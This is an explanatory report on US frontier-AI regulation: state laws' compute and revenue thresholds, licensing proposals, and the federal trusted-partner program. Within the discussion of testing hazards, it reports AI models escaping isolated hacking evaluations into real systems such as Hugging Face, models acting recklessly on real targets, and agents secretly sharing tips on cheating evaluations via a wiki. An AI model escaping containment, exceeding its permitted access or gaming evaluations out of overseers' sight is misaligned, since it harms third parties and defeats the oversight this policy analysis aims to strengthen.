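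Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance because both need continuous attention. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail, and attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate widely used AI systems. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later, and the process of developing drugs changes little from year to year.

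The comparison works best for models that a company runs on its own servers. Published weights are more like a drug that has been shipped, because the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger would apply to a company's AI research spending in the previous calendar year or its planned spending for the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and mention spending on computing power as an alternative measure. They expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a technical one, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do.

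One objection is that a company could divide its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this. For example, banking regulators look at whether companies are under common control, and labour law can treat closely linked businesses as one employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan also count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so attempts to evade the law would be easy to notice. Their reply is less convincing for foreign developers, because an American regulator may struggle to obtain their accounts.

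Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer to the objection that companies behind the frontier could become dangerous too. If much weaker models could help people make biological weapons, a rule for the biggest spenders would miss many of the developers whose models posed that risk. The two reply that the leading firms would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. To deal with the others, they suggest a separate set of rules for those companies if there are few enough of them, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

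### California's two tiers

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It combines the two approaches by using training compute to determine which developers it covers and revenue to determine how much they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan had thought that using a compute trigger for company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step.

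California's law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification towards the 10^26 operations. This settles whether to count work done after the initial training, where developers now do much of their work. The law does not specify whether failed runs or computing power used to generate training data also count.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must:

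- publish a short report when it deploys a new frontier model, giving basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use;
- report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
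- let employees who work on these risks report serious dangers without retaliation.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

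Developers with more than $500 million in revenue have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, use outside assessors, respond to incidents and protect unreleased weights from theft. The framework must also cover the risks of using models internally. They must review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Their reports on new models must summarize their risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators.

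The framework therefore covers several of the company-level risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, including insider threats and poor internal governance. The law's list of topics includes stolen weights but not stolen training methods.

A test can harm an outside company without creating a duty to report the incident. An incident is reportable only if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, if loss of control or unauthorized access to weights has led to death or injury, or if a model has deceived its developer to defeat controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, nobody is known to have been hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception ground could have applied.

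The penalties also favour small developers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, including for breaking its own framework. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so one that concealed a deadly incident would break the law but not risk that fine. Its employees could still sue over retaliation.

To address opponents' concerns, legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and these will take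 effect only if the legislature adopts them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor requested after vetoing SB 1047, described thresholds as imperfect but often necessary. It recommended that policymakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as where it is set. California can do both, but only by passing another law, which may be too slow.

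### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a thorough revision in March 2026. The revised law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The revision brought New York's law close to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the revision replaced a compute-based definition of "large" developers with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An early text of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, would also have covered models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The final law has no such clause, so a developer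 can copy abilities from a frontier model and stay outside the law if its own training compute is low enough.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the main addition to the other states' rules. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how well the developer's internal controls work. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may not make payment depend on the result, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

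| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
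| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

A required disclosure statement is the closest any of these laws comes to an entry condition. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. It must also pay a share of the oversight office's costs. But the statement only gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the law sets no standard of competence or safety for it to meet. Illinois has a similar rule. Both rules apply only to companies that are already large, so a newcomer doesn't have to file anything before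 it starts testing.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported. Its audit requirement applies to both companies but not to most start-ups, so they seem unlikely to have supported it because it would hurt smaller rivals more, as established firms sometimes do. For a company that grows past $500 million in revenue, the requirement takes effect after 90 days or in January 2028, whichever is later.

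The European Union has no such revenue tier. Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026) that the EU's safety rules apply to companies that have trained a model with at least 10^25 operations and deployed it there, unless regulators grant a waiver. This compute threshold is a tenth of the American one.

The state laws may not survive in their present form. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards California's and New York's as prime targets.

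### Three companies under two triggers

Three invented companies show how much the choice of trigger matters. The first is a large laboratory with $10 billion in annual revenue. The second is a start-up that has raised several billion dollars but has only just begun to sell anything. The third is a small firm that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it, or trains it a little further, to answer questions about tax law.

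| | Large laboratory | Well-funded start-up | Small adapting firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 million | $5 million |
| Annual spending on AI research | $8 billion | $1.5 billion | $1 million |
| Own training compute | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^20 |
| Under SB 53 | Large frontier developer, all duties | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Probably no duties |
| Under the $1 billion trigger | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
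| Permission needed to test | No | No | No |

The start-up meets some triggers but not others. Under SB 53 it needs no safety framework and doesn't have to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. If it had stopped training at 9 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 would not cover it, even though it would be spending just as much on research. One real company like this is Safe Superintelligence, which was founded in 2024 and had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling a product, though it has not disclosed how much computing power it uses.

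Revenue is a poor measure of the danger a developer poses. A company that sells nothing may still be testing a very powerful model internally, where customers and outside researchers can't see its faults. Revenue is also a poor measure of resources, since a start-up with little revenue but $1.5 billion to spend on research can afford to write a safety framework. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the "large" category aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers", which gives the department a good reason to recommend adding a spending test.

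The start-up's status could change even if its technology didn't. If its revenue rose to $600 million in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer in January 2028. It would qualify immediately if a company with high revenue bought control of it, because SB 53 adds up the revenue of all affiliates. That rule also answers part of the objection about subsidiaries, since a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI research in a subsidiary with no sales.

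How SB 53 treats the small firm depends on how one reads its definitions. By a common rule of thumb, fine-tuning takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning a model with 30 billion parameters on a billion tokens of tax documents would need 1.8 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/500,000 of the threshold. But if the original developer had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the tax model might itself be a frontier model, because SB 53 counts the original training run toward a modified model's compute.

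The firm would probably still not be a frontier developer, because California's definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". New York uses the same wording. Illinois refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold, which makes it less clear whose computing power counts. Davis Wright Tremaine says that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models fall outside New York's law, but fine-tuning also modifies the model. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises companies to estimate cumulative compute for both the models they have trained and those they have fine-tuned.

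SB 1047 would have handled this case more clearly because it set a separate threshold for fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25 operations, far more than the tax firm would ever use. A similar clause could save small firms from paying for legal advice about a law that legislators did not intend for them.

### What the exemptions leave out

*More on SB 53*, a critical essay on the law, calls its company thresholds "politically understandable but logically inconsistent". A dangerous model is dangerous whoever owns it. The thresholds make more sense as a way to direct limited regulatory effort, provided that the most dangerous models come from the largest companies.

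That is still true of new capabilities, but the lead is short. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general index of capabilities. The lag in hacking ability may be somewhat longer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the leading open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

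These indexes combine test results and may miss differences that matter in practice. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also judged that GLM-5.3 and another open-weight model, Kimi K3, could do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. If the lag in hacking ability holds, by early 2027 open-weight models will match the closed models available in July 2026, the month of the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so such a model may be more useful to a criminal than a better one that refuses to help.

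A developer is not exempt just because its models are a few months behind the leading ones. Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, so it would have the full set of duties for any open-weight model that passed the compute threshold. The exemptions matter most for developers that reach similar capabilities with less compute, and for start-ups with large budgets and little revenue. A $1 billion spending trigger would cover many of those start-ups but would miss a company that found a cheaper way to build a powerful model.

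A lower revenue threshold would still leave a separate gap for careless testing, because SB 53 regulates the companies that train models. A small company could download a capable open-weight model, switch off its safeguards and test its hacking ability on a badly isolated network. It would have no duties under SB 53 unless its own training work made it a frontier developer. The same is true of outside evaluators such as Irregular, whose configuration error let several developers' models reach real systems. A large developer's framework must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum standard for how those assessors isolate their tests.

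## Proposals to license AI developers before they train or test

A licensing law would require a developer to show a government body that it was fit to train or test an advanced model, and would make it illegal to do either without permission. It could also set standards for careful testing that the developer would have to meet before starting, which none of the state laws does. The United States has no such licensing law. Proposals for one date back to 2023, and the case for them depends partly on whether testing an AI model is itself dangerous.

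### Three licences for one model

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how a government could license each of three stages: setting up the data center, training the model and deploying it. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, uses Microsoft and OpenAI as his example.

Microsoft would first need a licence for the data centers in which OpenAI trains its models. No model exists at this stage, so the regulator would judge the site and its owner, mainly on security. Smith worries that a rival country could steal a model from a poorly protected computing cluster before its developer released it.

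OpenAI would then apply for a license to develop a model in one of the approved data centers. It would have to control access to the model, guard against leaks by insiders, and protect the weights with safeguards built into the hardware. It would also have to test the model for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals during training. The regulator would therefore approve the company based on its practices and learn about the model as training went on.

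At the deployment stage, most of the evidence would concern the model. OpenAI would have to show that the model behaved safely and that the company had dealt with any problems it found in testing. It might also have to monitor the model's inputs and outputs after release, because Smith expects new capabilities and faults to appear in many models only then.

| Licence | Applicant | What it must prove about itself | What it must prove about the model |
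|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | Owner of the computing cluster | Secure facilities and hardware | Nothing |
| Development | Developer | Access controls, protection against insiders, secure weights | Results of tests during training |
| Deployment | Developer | A sound evaluation process, monitoring after release | Safe behaviour, with known problems fixed |

A legislature could merge these into one licence. It could also require only a deployment licence and make it depend on how the company had trained the model. The second option would give developers a reason to be careful during training, but the regulator might discover poor security only after someone had stolen the weights.

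Smith treats testing as a safeguard and would require more tests for dangerous capabilities, but he doesn't discuss how a developer should contain those tests. He allows for licensing other companies that support frontier development, though his example doesn't include outside evaluators. The incidents of 2026 suggest that a licence should cover containment and outside evaluators.

### From the 2023 calls to the 2026 proposals

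At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published that July by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, considered licences for frontier models as one of several ways to enforce safety standards. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework for licensing advanced models through an independent oversight body.

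Altman later changed his position. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. That September, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill that would have required developers to take part in a federal testing program before deploying an advanced system. It would not have required the developers to be licensed.

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 is mainly a ban on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, gives a definition that includes AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody could develop or deploy such a system, however competent they were. Individuals who broke the ban could go to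 prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The definition may cover more systems than the bill's title suggests, and some models already on sale might qualify. It includes systems that someone could easily modify to perform at a human level, and the summary does not specify how many tasks count as a broad range.

For other advanced systems, the bill would pause development until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such a system, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. This is closer to approving individual systems than to licensing companies, though the department's rules could also set conditions for developers. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely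 to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed continuous supervision in August 2026. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These companies would not need a licence, but they would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards, name an officer responsible for it and admit government examiners. One team would test each company's models and another would examine its safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.

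In an emergency, senior officials could order a company to stop developing, using or releasing a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. ARI's plan would therefore give the government much of a licensing agency's power to stop dangerous work, without making newcomers wait for permission. However, a company could run a dangerous test before the examiners had looked at its set-up.

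### Registration, and licences for the examiners

In 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a national registry in which developers would disclose information instead of proving that they are competent. They suggested starting with models just larger than GPT-4, then the largest available. They chose that threshold because governments lacked knowledge of models above it, and did not claim that danger began there. Only the government would see the disclosures, and it could penalize fraud or omissions. Hadfield expects the burden to be light even for small developers.

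Commercial buyers who failed to check a model's registration could face penalties, much as employers can for failing to check that new workers are allowed to work in the country. This would also push foreign developers to register, since they would need registration to sell to American companies. If one developer disclosed a dangerous capability, the government could suspend rival models not yet tested for it. Software might have to check a model's status each time a customer used the model. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should have to check too.

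A registry of this kind begins at deployment, so it would do little to regulate testing. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it had no buyers who could check its registration status. To cover such a model, the law would have to require developers to register before training or testing. Even if developers only had to file a simple notice, the government would know whom to inspect, which the authorities in Reedley did not know.

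Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have also proposed licensing the examiners. The government would define an acceptable outcome, for example that a model does not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than it is without AI. Competing private firms would design the tests and safety requirements to achieve that outcome. Each developer would choose one of the firms as its regulator, and the government would license and oversee them. ARI would also let accredited private examiners do some of the work once enough exist, but the government would still judge whether a developer's framework is adequate.

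| Proposal | Type | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, 2024 | Licence | Approved data center and development licence | Deployment licence |
| Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023 | Registration | Nothing | Registration |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Prohibition and pause | Ban on superintelligence, pause for other advanced systems | Federal approval once the pause ends |
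| ARI, 2026 | Supervision | No permission needed | Framework that meets federal standards |

### Tests that reached other people's systems

According to the companies' own statements, the best-documented break-ins of 2026 happened during testing. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models got into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation of the models' hacking ability. The company described the test environment as highly isolated, but the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

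Anthropic's cases also happened during hacking evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the configuration error in Irregular's test environments arose from a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Anthropic had wrongly told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident from January, which it did not find until August. It also mentioned an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported in its own testing of an Anthropic model.

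Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki for about two months to share tips on cheating in evaluations. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and did not say when it had found out, so the link to testing rests more on press reports than on the company's account. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki.

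These incidents are strong evidence that testing can be hazardous, but they don't show that a licence would have prevented them. OpenAI and Anthropic would have passed almost any check of their funding, staff or experience. An inspector could not have been expected to find a software flaw that nobody knew about, but might have asked why OpenAI did not monitor its evaluation system by default.

The Anthropic incidents are a better argument for vetting. The company acknowledged that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and watching the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A regulator could require both, and could also ask testers to show, from inside the test environment, that nothing there can reach the internet. This would not favour large firms much, since a small evaluator could do the same.

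Inspecting how tests are set up would work better than sampling their results. In Anthropic's first review, six of the 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, produced the three incidents. An inspector who picked 100 runs at random would have had less than a 0.5% chance of seeing any of the six.

Anthropic has set its own requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking. Drug companies choose their investigators in a similar way, but under federal rules. A licence could extend such requirements to developers that wouldn't adopt them voluntarily.

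The models' behaviour mattered too. Anthropic first described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded that its models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. When it recreated part of one incident in a simulation, Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said of OpenAI's agent, "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (Stokel-Walker, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, 2026), which suggests that the responsibility lies with whoever set the task.

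Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this serious. An authority that vetted only the company would have missed the difference between these models, and one that relied on the company's evaluations might have missed it too. Containment is a more dependable safeguard because it does not require predicting what the model will do.

The incidents also can't show whether large operators are safer than small ones, because few organizations test models this capable and nobody has published comparable reviews of small firms' records.

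### Free speech, agency powers and due process

An American licensing law would probably face lawsuits. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the likely claims and concludes that a carefully written law could survive them. Mark and Scher both favour such controls, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence.

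The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before publication. A case about encryption software shows how this could affect AI licensing. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a federal rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A district court held that his code was speech, and an appeals panel largely agreed in 1999. But the panel's reasoning covered only source code, which programmers read, and not object code, which only instructs a machine. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's ruling, so it isn't binding precedent.

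Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss as speech, but not model weights, which resemble object code. A critic could answer that a language model's function is to produce language, so its technical and expressive parts are hard to separate. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that people create with a model as their own speech.

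Even if weights did count as speech, Mark and Scher believe the government could license their release as an "administrative" prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set conditions for such licensing, including a quick decision and prompt court review. ARI's 72-hour limit on emergency orders follows the same logic. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

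The speech objection therefore seems strongest for open-weight models, because developers would need a licence to publish them. It is weaker for tests inside a company. A rule requiring a developer to disconnect its test environment from the internet restricts how the developer runs an experiment but still lets it publish the results.

Limits on agency authority may be a bigger obstacle. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to make decisions of vast economic and political importance. An agency that tried to license AI developers under an older law would probably lose in court, so Congress would have to pass a new law. The agency would then have to write detailed rules, and Mark and Scher warn that the normal procedure may be too slow for AI. Congress could put the main criteria in the statute and let the agency update the technical standards,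 as ARI suggests.

Due process requires the government to use fair procedures before it takes away something a person or company is entitled to. Mark and Scher consider due process challenges a minor risk for a licensing law, but they advise Congress to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company that loses its licence halfway through a $100 million training run has a much stronger claim to notice and a hearing than a refused applicant, which has lost little. California's permit rules for automated vehicles already provide for notice and a hearing.

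### The policy case against licensing

Smith supports licensing but concedes that a badly designed system could entrench a few powerful companies or halt progress unnecessarily. The main difficulty is that every applicant must prepare documents and wait, even though the regulator has no proven way to tell which applicants will test safely. In 2024 Smith said the science of AI evaluation was in its infancy, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that it still has serious gaps. Without good measures, a regulator may judge applicants by their paperwork, which large companies can produce most easily.

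Advocates can reply that some requirements don't depend on new science. A regulator can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, whether anyone monitors it and whether staff can shut it down. A licence limited to these checks would leave many risks unaddressed, but it would address the failures behind the Anthropic incidents and be harder to use to keep out new developers.

Smith's separate licence for data centers could also help small developers. A start-up that rented computing power from an approved provider would not need approval for a facility of its own, much as a small drug company can use an established trial unit. However, the licence would give more power to cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which have invested in leading AI developers and could favour those developers over their rivals.

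Delay is another problem. If a regulator took 30 days to review each dangerous test, as the FDA does with applications for drug trials, a developer that ran ten such tests a year, one after another, would spend 300 days waiting. Licensing the operator once would avoid most of this delay, but the regulator would have to rely on inspections to learn how the company's tests were changing. Inspectors would also need expertise that is scarce in government. Smith suggests that the Department of Energy could draw on its national laboratories, and the Department of Commerce on its experience with AI testing and export controls. Others prefer a new agency.

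The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing could not keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands, because the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling. A licence would bind law-abiding companies but not criminals or many foreign developers. This is a strong objection to using licences to stop the spread of AI, but a weaker one to using them to prevent accidents, since the known break-ins involved prominent companies that would have had to comply. The objection becomes more serious as open-weight models improve, because more people will be able to run dangerous tests without dealing with a regulator.

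Licensing also gives officials leverage over the companies they approve, which they could use to reward political allies or punish critics. Clear criteria in the statute and quick access to the courts would reduce this danger. But the danger also exists without a licensing law. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the Trump administration's interventions over unreleased models in June 2026 as a de facto licensing scheme, and it had none of the published rules a statute would provide.

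## The US trusted partner program: who gets powerful models early

Until June 2026, AI companies decided for themselves which outsiders could use a powerful model before its general release. An executive order then gave the federal government a say in choosing them and called them "trusted partners". The government has not published what an organization must do to become one.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI chose participants

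Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to let selected organizations use a preview of Claude Mythos, its most advanced model at the time. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in important software first.

Anthropic (2026) named 11 other founding members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The company also gave access to more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software and offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*.

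Anthropic therefore chose participants largely for the software they maintained. This makes sense for defence, because fixing one flaw in the Linux operating system protects everyone who uses it. But it also favoured large firms, including Amazon and Google, which are both founding members and investors in Anthropic.

OpenAI created a similar group, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that both companies had chosen who received their most powerful models and often included major customers.

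On June 2, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organizations to the first 50 or so. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of work with the US government and others before the expansion. It also reports that participants had found, though not necessarily repaired, more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

Each new participant protects more software but also gives intruders and dishonest employees another way to reach the model. If every participant had an independent 0.5% chance of a serious security failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure that year would be about 22% with 50 participants and 63% with 200. Anthropic required each newcomer to meet its security standards, so it was already vetting operators before the government became formally involved.

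### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic announced the expansion. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
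2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

The government therefore gets the model before the partners do. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the 30 days run before release to the partners, not before release to the public. The order does not limit how long the partners may then have the model before its public release. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial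 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The process starts with a benchmark that measures what a model can do, regardless of who made it. Organizations are assessed later, when partners are chosen to receive the model. The order does not require anyone to check whether the developer tests its own models safely.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue to enforce section 3(c).

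### Requests and export controls

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers and placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, they forced Anthropic to remove the models from public access. The company got the controls lifted on June 30, after weeks of negotiation.

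The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, and when it announced the limited launch on June 26, it said it had shared the participants' names with the government. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Anthropic was also restricting new models to approved customers.

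None of this took place under the voluntary framework, which officials had not yet written. OpenAI's executives told reporters this at the time, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8, 12 days after the limited launch.

CNBC reported on July 17 that officials were now dictating which companies could use the newest models, according to two people familiar with the matter. One of them said the government would have to explicitly approve the participants in future rollouts through Glasswing and Daybreak. That week the administration had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find and fix software flaws. A source told CNBC that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of deciding who got access to new models.

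A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The official said that testing and meetings with government experts are voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of ...".

Both accounts could be partly true, because a company may be legally free to refuse a request and still expect trouble if it does. OpenAI accepted its limits two weeks after the government had taken a rival's models off the market, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, regards that action as an implicit threat to every developer. OpenAI has confirmed that the government asked for a limited launch and learned who was taking part, but only anonymous sources have suggested that officials rejected anyone or added names.

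### What is known of the framework

An official announced on August 3 that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, the White House went through it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies present agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders know its contents only from people who attended or heard about the briefings.

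Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither.
- It excludes open-weight models and does not restrict them after release.
- During the government's review, a model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review.
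- Companies should submit models that are close to release, not early versions.

It isn't clear whose employees the access limits cover. Nolan read them as applying to the developer's own staff, which would make them one of the few American measures that restrict how a company uses an unreleased model internally.

Isolation and logging are useful precautions, but they come late because of the preference for nearly finished models. They would not have applied to the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

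The exemption for open-weight models could help or hurt the companies that make them. These companies avoid a review that could delay a launch, but Nolan reported that some expect customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Nothing technical prevents it, since a developer controls its weights until it publishes them and could give officials or partners early access in the same way as OpenAI.

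The briefings did not explain how partners would be chosen. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear who would qualify, or whether any foreign government could. By September, membership was highly sought after, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, although the administration had not explained how the program worked.

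### The case for secrecy and speed

The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. But some secrecy is easy to justify. If the NSA published its benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and hostile governments would learn which hacking techniques worry the agency most. Developers also need to be sure that officials will not leak their trade secrets, which the order requires the framework to protect.

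These reasons don't apply as well to the criteria for partners. Suppose the government required a partner to control who uses the model, keep logs and report intrusions within a day. An organization that read this list could satisfy it only by doing those things, which is what the government would want. Officials might still need to keep some information secret, such as intelligence about a particular applicant, but they could still publish the general criteria.

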